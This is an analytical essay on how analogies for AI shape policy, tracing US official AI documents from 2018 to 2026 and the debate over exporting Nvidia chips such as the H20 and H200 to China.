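People can cite steamships and codebreaking to present AI as a superweapon, or battleships and fighter aircraft to argue against that view. The choice matters because each comparison directs attention to particular policies. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI and what each one emphasises to policymakers. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons emphasises geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity emphasises use across many industries, the relative value of capital and labour, and inequality. Depending on which of these comparisons it starts with, a ministry will focus on who else might get AI or on who is failing to use it.

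These effects can last. For over a decade, the US military treated "cyberspace" as a domain of war like land, sea, air and space, which Maas says supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In a more recent example from AI Frontiers, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer. Hassabis called for an international institution and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

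A metaphor rarely determines people's policy preferences entirely. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more policing than those who read about it as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

Maas proposes asking which features a comparison highlights, whether AI has them, what the comparison hides, and which other analogies would capture the same features, rather than looking for one correct analogy. The *Dreadnought* comparison, for example, highlights a race to build large, expensive objects that rivals can count. That fits data centres reasonably well, but it hides the fact that companies can copy software and sell it to millions of customers. Codebreaking highlights a secret advantage that a rival may not notice, which fits cyberattacks but not the gradual automation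 of factories.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, proposes a different comparison. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, classes AGI as an information technology that has military effects only through other systems, such as pipelines or fighter jets. She calls such technologies "non-kinetic" and compares them with kinetic ones, which include aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission:

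| | Kinetic technologies | Non-kinetic technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Nuclear fission, chemical and biological weapons, aviation, spaceflight | Internet, radio spectrum, automation |
| Typical controls | Treaties, some with inspections or enforcement | Technical standards, voluntary norms or nothing |

Arms control has usually relied on tests, quantities or uses that other countries can observe. Dumbacher therefore expects governments to manage AGI mainly through norms and regulation, and thinks their poor record with information technology is a better guide than the nuclear treaties. Her comparison is a reason to doubt that there will be an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

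Her distinction between kinetic and non-kinetic technologies needs as much scrutiny as the nuclear analogy. She says non-kinetic technologies have had informal arrangements at best, but the international radio regulations and the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime are binding treaties. She also counts autonomous weapons as kinetic, although the only control she lists for them is a political declaration. Treaties may therefore depend less on the nature of a technology than on whether governments can see violations and want the same limits.

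Dumbacher also argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its uses were "both transparent and integrated into military capabilities". British codebreaking is a strong counterexample. It worked for years because Germany could not see it. The intelligence did have to reach commanders who could use it, so the requirement for integration holds up better than the one for transparency.

One guard against cherry-picking is to choose cases by a rule before looking at their results, such as taking every major technology since 1800 with both civilian and military uses. A fair list would include disappointments like the Me 262 as well as the famous successes, and it would still be short. The scholars whose work Hatz reviews warn that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun under other policies. The same is true of the Opium War, so these cases are safer for finding the conditions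 that made a lead decisive than for calculating the odds that AI will give anyone a decisive lead.

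## How US official documents have described AI since 2018

American officials have compared AI with the space race, the Industrial Revolution and the Manhattan Project, sometimes within the same year. Almost all of their documents contain lines that fit the superweapon framing and others that fit the general-purpose framing, so it is safer to judge each document by what officials feared losing and what they ordered. The documents also differ in authority. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but only Congress can provide new money, and an advisory commission can do neither.

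### Borrowing from industry, 2018–2019

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) lists AI among eight technologies needed to "fight and win the wars of the future", alongside hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The Pentagon worried that rivals and terrorists could also get new technology because so much of it came from commercial firms, and that this might erode the superiority American forces were used to. It promised to "invest broadly" in military AI and to apply commercial breakthroughs quickly, but did not say how much it would spend.

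In its first AI strategy, the Department of Defense (2018) wrote that AI was "poised to transform every industry" and would affect every part of the department. Most of its examples were undramatic, such as predicting when parts would fail, managing stocks of spares, analysing images and cutting paperwork. The department expected the most important uses to come from troops experimenting far from headquarters, which fits Ding's account of diffusion.

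The strategy's main instrument was a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which would turn prototypes into tools for the whole department. The center was to focus on near-term adoption and leave long-range research to other bodies.

Both Pentagon documents warn, in nearly the same words, that failure would mean obsolete equipment, weaker alliances, and less access to foreign markets, leading to a lower standard of living. In the defence strategy, the warning is about failing to meet the country's defence objectives as a whole. The AI strategy in effect takes this general warning about American decline and applies it to the failure to adopt AI.

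President Trump's first executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), begins with economic growth. It directed agencies to open more government data to researchers, plan technical standards, train workers and reduce barriers to using AI. It also called for a plan, possibly classified, to protect the American advantage from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump wanted to open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical American technology from rivals, and nearly every later document combines these two aims.

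The order required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority "as appropriate" to their missions and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", so an agency could have complied with a very small increase in spending.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence act. According to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021), its 15 members produced a 752-page final report. In the report's opening, as reprinted in NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the commissioners wrote that AI was not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, that the AI contest was unlike the race to the moon, and that AI was "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". In the next sentence, they used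 Thomas Edison's description of electricity, "a field of fields", to explain what AI would be like.

The passage contradicts itself if read literally. The commissioners probably meant that AI would be broader than electricity, an unusually strong version of the general-purpose framing. But they also stated that "we must win the AI competition" with China, according to The Washington Times (2021), which reports that they urged the government to spend billions of dollars. Chinascope lists their proposals, which included recruiting talent from around the world, making more chips at home and having the armed forces and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025.

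The commission's proposals became government policy only where Congress or the president adopted them. Its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, signed the 2021 report, which described a competition in which a country's schools, chip factories and immigration rules all mattered. He later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which discusses AI as a possible route to a strategic monopoly.

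### From dangerous models to a Manhattan Project

President Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), fits neither framing very well. It describes AI's potential "for both promise and peril", and the perils it lists first are fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, followed by lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. The list doesn't include an arms race, and the order attributes the danger to irresponsible use, mostly within the United States.

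Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 came closer to treating certain models as weapons. It focused on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and warned that a government that failed to use them quickly and responsibly could lose ground to its competitors. The memorandum asked the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models before release. Testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden also made foreign spying on American AI companies a higher priority for the intelligence agencies, and told officials to ease immigration for AI specialists and speed up data centre construction.

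These instructions treat AI as a general-purpose technology from which a few dangerous abilities may emerge. They do not put the government in charge of building AI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed something much closer to that a month later. In its November 2024 annual report, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That second condition describes superintelligence, so it is unclear what the programme would have to build to succeed.

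The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defense secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to allocate industrial goods. Suppliers must fill DX orders before orders with a lower rating or none. If a manufacturer could make ten large electrical transformers in a year and AI projects with the rating wanted eight, only two would remain for hospitals, factories and ordinary power companies.

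This arrangement would differ from the original Manhattan Project because private companies would still do the work. The scale of spending is also very different. A 2009 study by Deborah Stine for the Congressional Research Service put the Manhattan Project's spending at about 0.4 percent of American output in its peak year, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend about five times that in 2026 without any such programme. Money is therefore not the strongest reason for a government project, which would have to be justified by its other effects, such as those on secrecy, security, and the power to decide who gets chips and electricity first.

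The commission cannot start a programme itself. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress took a much smaller step and told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI.

### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025 and asked for a new plan, which the White House published that July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. *Winning the Race* says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it as it won the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, all at the same time.

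The plan's diagnosis is much closer to Ding's than to Aschenbrenner's. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck to the country getting AI's full benefits. It recommends training, faster permits for data centres and power lines, places where companies can try out AI under lighter rules, and support for open models. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations". The plan also covers chip controls and exports, and Trump ordered an export programme on the day the plan was released.

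Most of the plan consists of recommendations that agencies need further orders, rules or funds to carry out. Trump signed one such order, aimed at state AI laws, in December 2025. In it, the White House (2025) predicts that leadership in AI will bring "dominance across many domains", and a few lines later takes credit for encouraging adoption across the economy.

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025) is the closest a president has come to announcing a Manhattan Project for AI. The executive order, signed on 24 November, opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It assigns the work to the Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories.

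The Genesis order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for designing experiments and testing ideas. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* reports that officials had 120 days to catalogue suitable datasets and also had to develop ways to record where the data came from. The expected results include new materials, semiconductors and energy technologies. Some of these would have military uses, but the order doesn't direct anyone to build AGI or to keep American AI research secret. Like other executive orders, it could not provide new money by itself.

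The Genesis order and the US-China commission's report both mention the Manhattan Project, so a count of mentions would group them together, but only the commission proposed a race to AGI. The order uses the comparison to describe how hard Trump wanted people to work, while the report uses it to describe the goal of being first to acquire a particular capability.

### Defence and security orders in 2026

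In January 2026 the Pentagon, which Trump had renamed the Department of War, published a new National Defense Strategy and a separate AI strategy. The defence strategy mentions AI only briefly, mainly as a help in reviving arms production. The AI strategy is far more urgent in tone. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned systems. He chose seven leading projects, from drone swarms to AI agents for office work, and wanted commercial companies' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

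That deadline is sensible under both framings. If the American lead over China is seven months, a department that takes a year to adopt a new model uses up the whole lead, while one that takes 30 days uses up about a seventh of it. But the deadline assumes that companies will sell roughly the same models to the military and the public. A government that thought it was about to own a decisive weapon would be unlikely to wait for the public release.

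Trump came closer to weapons policy in June 2026, when he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an AI oversight order that concerns the hacking abilities of new models. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The signed order requires several agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which systems cross it and count as "covered frontier models".

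Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Most of the other instructions are defensive. Officials must protect federal networks, set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

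Having an intelligence agency set a secret threshold resembles how governments handle weapons. Helping a rural hospital fix its software builds the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Both are reasonable responses to a model that can find thousands of software flaws.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The new term therefore also covers simple software such as a program that recommends films. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces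 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a new definition to Congress.

The new name makes official documents harder to interpret, because a federal "Super Intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with systems that surpass people. The name is not evidence that the government has adopted the superweapon framing. Giella notes that the Energy Department announced Genesis awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 listed projects from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names. One of them uses AI agents to reason about what lies underground.

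On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep America ahead in a technology "which many say is bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" (quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Both comparisons come from economic history, but Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They are to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

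*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have. Its clearest task is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. Until then, the Force is better evidence of who has the president's attention than of what the government will do.

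### Trump's statements on risk

Trump's public view of the dangers changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). Two weeks later he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord, under which the industry would in effect regulate itself.

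In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). On 4 December, Giella reports, he said the technology "might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

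Trump's policy changed much less than his tone, which had moved a long way from "hoax". The June order had already ruled out compulsory licences for frontier models, and the September accord was voluntary too. Throughout, he seemed more worried about slowing American companies than about what their models might do. He did not consistently support the superweapon framing. A president who believed that a private company was about to finish a decisive weapon would have strong reasons to take control of it, and Trump had shown little interest in doing so.

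### Words and instruments

The table rates the weapon language and economy-wide language in the main documents. Weapon language is strong if a document compares AI policy with a weapons programme, and moderate if it promises military advantage or "dominance", or describes AI as a serious security threat. Economy-wide language is strong if a document predicts that AI will change most industries or drive growth. These ratings are judgements, and another reader might move some of them by one step.

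| Document | Weapon language | Economy-wide language | Concrete instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Strategy, 2018 | Moderate | Weak | Pledge to invest in military AI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2018 | Moderate | Strong | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Executive order on AI leadership, 2019 | Weak | Strong | Research priority, data, standards, training |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Moderate | Strong | None, advice only |
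| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Moderate | Moderate | Voluntary model tests, counterintelligence, immigration |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Strong | Weak | None, advice only |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Moderate | Strong | Recommendations to agencies, some followed by orders |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Strong | Strong | Shared computing and data for science, with deadlines |
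| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Moderate | Weak | Seven projects, new models within 30 days |
| Executive order on frontier models, June 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Classified tests, voluntary early access, cyber defence |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Weak | Strong | A report within 120 days |

How dramatically a document describes AI is a poor guide to the policy instruments it uses. The Manhattan Project appears in a non-binding report and in an order to build a platform for scientists. The most weapon-like procedure in the table, the secret threshold for hacking ability, comes from an order with fairly restrained language. Searching these texts for dramatic words can also mislead because the words may not be about AI in particular. In the 2018 defence strategy, "decisive advantages for any likely conflict" refers to the armed forces as a whole, with AI as a small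 part.

A document can use both framings without contradicting itself, because a general-purpose technology has military uses. "Race" can also refer to two kinds of contest. Coming second may be worth nothing if AGI is a superweapon, but the runner-up in a race to build the largest AI ecosystem still has customers and gets much of the benefit. The Action Plan describes the second kind but compares it with the space race, which had a defined end.

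There are political reasons too. Talk of a dangerous rival helps persuade people to act quickly, and the promise of growth gives more of them a reason to support the plan. Agencies also have different jobs, and a long document has room for all of them. Officials may also be unsure which framing is right, in which case preparing for both is sensible.

The framings conflict when a government has to apply both to the same model. The Action Plan encourages companies to release open-weight models and also calls for the government to help protect American AI from theft. An official can follow both recommendations by supporting the release of weaker models and guarding the strongest. But a company whose new model is both the best in the world and useful throughout industry has to choose between releasing the weights and protecting them, since anyone can download weights that have been released.

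## Chip exports: denying computing power or selling American technology

A government document can promise both military dominance and economic growth, but export officials must either approve or refuse a shipment of chips to China. Since 2022, the American government has gone back and forth between allowing and blocking these sales. People who want to withhold chips tend to see AGI as a superweapon, while those who want to sell them tend to see it as a general-purpose technology.

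### The case for denial and the case for sales

Leading AI models depend on specialised chips, so withholding the best chips from China should let American laboratories reach each new capability first. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he thinks China is several years behind in making such chips in quantity, and that AI powerful enough to upset the balance of power will very likely arrive within those years. He fears that self-improving AI would then make the leader hard to catch.

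Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of selling chips to China. He wants the United States to get the best chips first and have the most of them, but also to compete in China. Sales there bring in money for research and keep Chinese developers, who by his count are half the world's total, working with Nvidia's software. They also take customers from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Chinese companies publish many free models, and if these run best on Huawei's chips, Huang expects buyers in India, the Middle East and Africa to choose Huawei too.

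| | What denial must assume | What sales must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The next few years matter most | Market position over a decade or more matters most |
| Substitution | Chinese factories can't soon replace the missing chips | Chinese factories can replace them, and will improve faster if they have the market to themselves |
| Lock-in | Chinese buyers will switch to domestic chips when they can, whatever they buy now | Developers who build on American chips find it costly to leave |

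Suppose the United States sells China 100 units of computing power every year. In the first year Chinese factories still sell everything they can make, so China gains the full 100. But the competition discourages investment in those factories, so they make 30 fewer units than they otherwise would in the second year, 60 fewer in the third, and so on. From the fifth year, China gets less computing power each year than it would have without the sales, but its cumulative total doesn't fall behind until the eighth.

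These numbers are invented, but they show that Amodei and Huang could agree about every effect of a sale and still disagree about whether to make it. If the critical period ends in three years, the sale helps China when it matters most, but if the contest lasts twenty years, the sale may set China back.

The argument that chip sales to China fund American research also depends on supply. If factories are already making all the chips they can and American customers would buy every one, a sale to China only replaces a sale at home.

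### Performance thresholds

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that passed two thresholds. The first was 4,800 for processing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). The second was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

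Nvidia's A100 exceeded both export limits, so the company made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

BIS (2023) closed this gap with a rule that took effect that November, meant to stop China from obtaining technology to modernise its armed forces. The rule dropped the data-exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also covered less powerful chips that packed a lot of processing into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed just below the new limits. The chip was slow at calculation, but its very fast memory made it good at running trained models.

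| Chip | TPP | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | Allowed, stopped in April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Applications normally refused |

New rules in December 2024 extended the export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its chip industry. The second aim makes sense only if the controls hurt Chinese chipmakers more by cutting off equipment and parts than they help them by removing foreign competition.

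### The diffusion rule and the H20

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Its AI diffusion rule gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to chips, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on China. It also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries, but much of the world learned from it that American supply would be rationed.

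Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, so for 18 months companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July officials said they would grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which is the lock-in argument. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the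 chip.

### The full-stack export programme

On 23 July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages covering the whole technology stack: chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as farming or health care. Each proposal must name target countries and comply with export controls. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

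This follows the general-purpose framing closely, since a hospital in Kenya needs working software and someone to maintain it more than it needs chips. The lock-in argument is also stronger for poorer countries than for the large Chinese companies. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Huang that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and that users in poorer countries want models that run well out of the box. He is probably right about those users, but ByteDance and Tencent have engineers who can do the work of switching.

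### Permission to sell the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. Taking a share of the revenue does not reduce a military danger, so this condition makes sense only if the sale is mainly a commercial matter.

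BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such applications. They would now consider each one individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions also protect the American lead in computing:

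- Exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received.
- The buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

China can buy up to half as many H200s as American customers have received. A rule of this kind treats computing power as something in which the United States should stay ahead, rather than as a weapon like the bomb, which no country would sell to a rival on such terms.

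EconoTimes reported that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, but that the records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

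By then Beijing was the larger obstacle. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says Washington had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

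Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the quarter's sales come to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

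### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei attacked the H200 decision, saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In the essay, he mocked the tech-stack argument by extending the comparison to a seller who then brags that "the missile casings are made by Boeing".

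Huang's replies answered different comparisons, though people often quote them as if they all answered this sentence. In the April podcast, Patel repeated the comparison from memory, in a version where Boeing did the bragging, and Huang answered, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." Patel then compared chips with enriched uranium, which Huang called "a lousy analogy" because "it's a chip that they can make themselves". In a Stanford class in May, he called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, Tom's Hardware reported.

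Amodei's comparison is an exaggeration. A chip isn't a weapon, most of its uses are ordinary, and China already has both nuclear weapons and AI chips. But Huang's example of his family is not a good answer, because we can learn little about a data centre with 100,000 graphics chips from one in a home computer. Patel argued more carefully that advanced chips enable "a weapon of a kind", since a country with more of them can train better hacking models and run more copies. Huang replied that the same could be said of electricity. That is true, but the United States does not control most of the world's electricity, so it cannot withhold it.

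Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Huang sells chips and Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories that want to buy them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identifies a deeper difference. He finds no hint in the first half of the interview that Huang thinks he is running anything other than an ordinary hardware business, though a very large and profitable one. If AI will transform military power within a few years, a company's market share afterwards is a minor concern.

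### Chinese computing power and chip output

Estimates of China's computing power vary widely. Patel put China's capacity to produce computing power at a tenth of America's. Huang called the amount in China "enormous" but said the United States had a hundred times more than anywhere else. Kahl put the American total at about seven times China's.

The figures for domestic chips are just as uncertain. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Ten months later, Huang said it had shipped "millions". Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they are largely limited to older manufacturing technology. According to Patel, Huawei's 910C has between a third and half of the H200's performance. Huang replied that Chinese companies use twice as many. By Patel's estimate, 879,000 H200s would match the performance of about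 1.8 to 2.6 million 910Cs. Even if Huawei does ship millions, the approved sales could have added a great deal to Chinese supply.

Huang argues that China can make up for weaker chips by wiring together four or ten times as many, because it has so much spare electricity. But he also said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 50 times better than the previous Hopper generation, which he considers equivalent to what China can make. By those figures, ten times as many Hopper-class chips would give only a fifth of the performance of the Blackwell chips they replaced. The factor of 50 probably applies only to some uses, but the larger it is, the more China loses by being denied Blackwell.

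Patel also asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's yet add nothing to China's abilities. Huang said that buyers take the only option they have when there is no better one. This explains why Huawei grows when Nvidia is absent, but not why better chips would leave Chinese laboratories no stronger. A customer who chooses Nvidia over Huawei because its chips are better also gets more computing power.

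Model performance supports Huang more than the chip figures do. At Davos, Amodei said America was "many years" ahead in chipmaking, while the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese AI was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). America's large lead in chips has therefore produced only a small lead in models, perhaps partly because Chinese companies have used American chips as well as copying American methods. In an earlier interview with Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said China would need many more chips than before to keep making models nearly as good as the best. The leading Chinese companies have kept up since then, but nobody outside them knows exactly what hardware they used.

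Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s complicates both sides' arguments. If Chinese leaders thought the next few years would decide the balance of power, they would have had good reason to buy all the chips on offer. They seem to have cared more about building a domestic industry, or about avoiding dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off. But access to American chips also did not persuade China to stop making its own, as Huang's critics had predicted. Patel cites electric cars and smartphones, which Tesla and Apple sold in China for years while Chinese competitors caught up.

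### Smuggling and rented chips

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written statement, he repeated that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saw the stakes as more than commercial, saying, "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

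Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026) describes its rise in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on *New York Times* reporting. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singaporean firm and soon after BIS banned sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

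The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and that the Justice Department is investigating. McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the number of diverted chips the most important question, which the Senate hearing did not answer. In 2025, CNAS researchers estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

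Smuggling shows that some chips get past the export controls, but it also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good substitutes. Buyers who could get the same performance from Huawei would have little reason to pay a smuggler's premium and do without the manufacturer's support.

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. BIS restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would come to 2.7 times the limit. But a company might still rent smaller amounts from several operators, provided their data centres are not linked.

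The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This keeps the chips under American management, but it may annoy the countries that the full-stack programme needs as customers. BIS (2026) promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology while preventing its misuse. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

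At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company could legally buy an H200 with American and Chinese licences, but Nvidia wasn't shipping any. Blackwell chips remained off limits. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the Blackwell restrictions into law for at least 18 months, so a president could no longer reverse them as quickly as Trump reversed the policy on the H20. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban sales to China of more of ASML's chipmaking machines.

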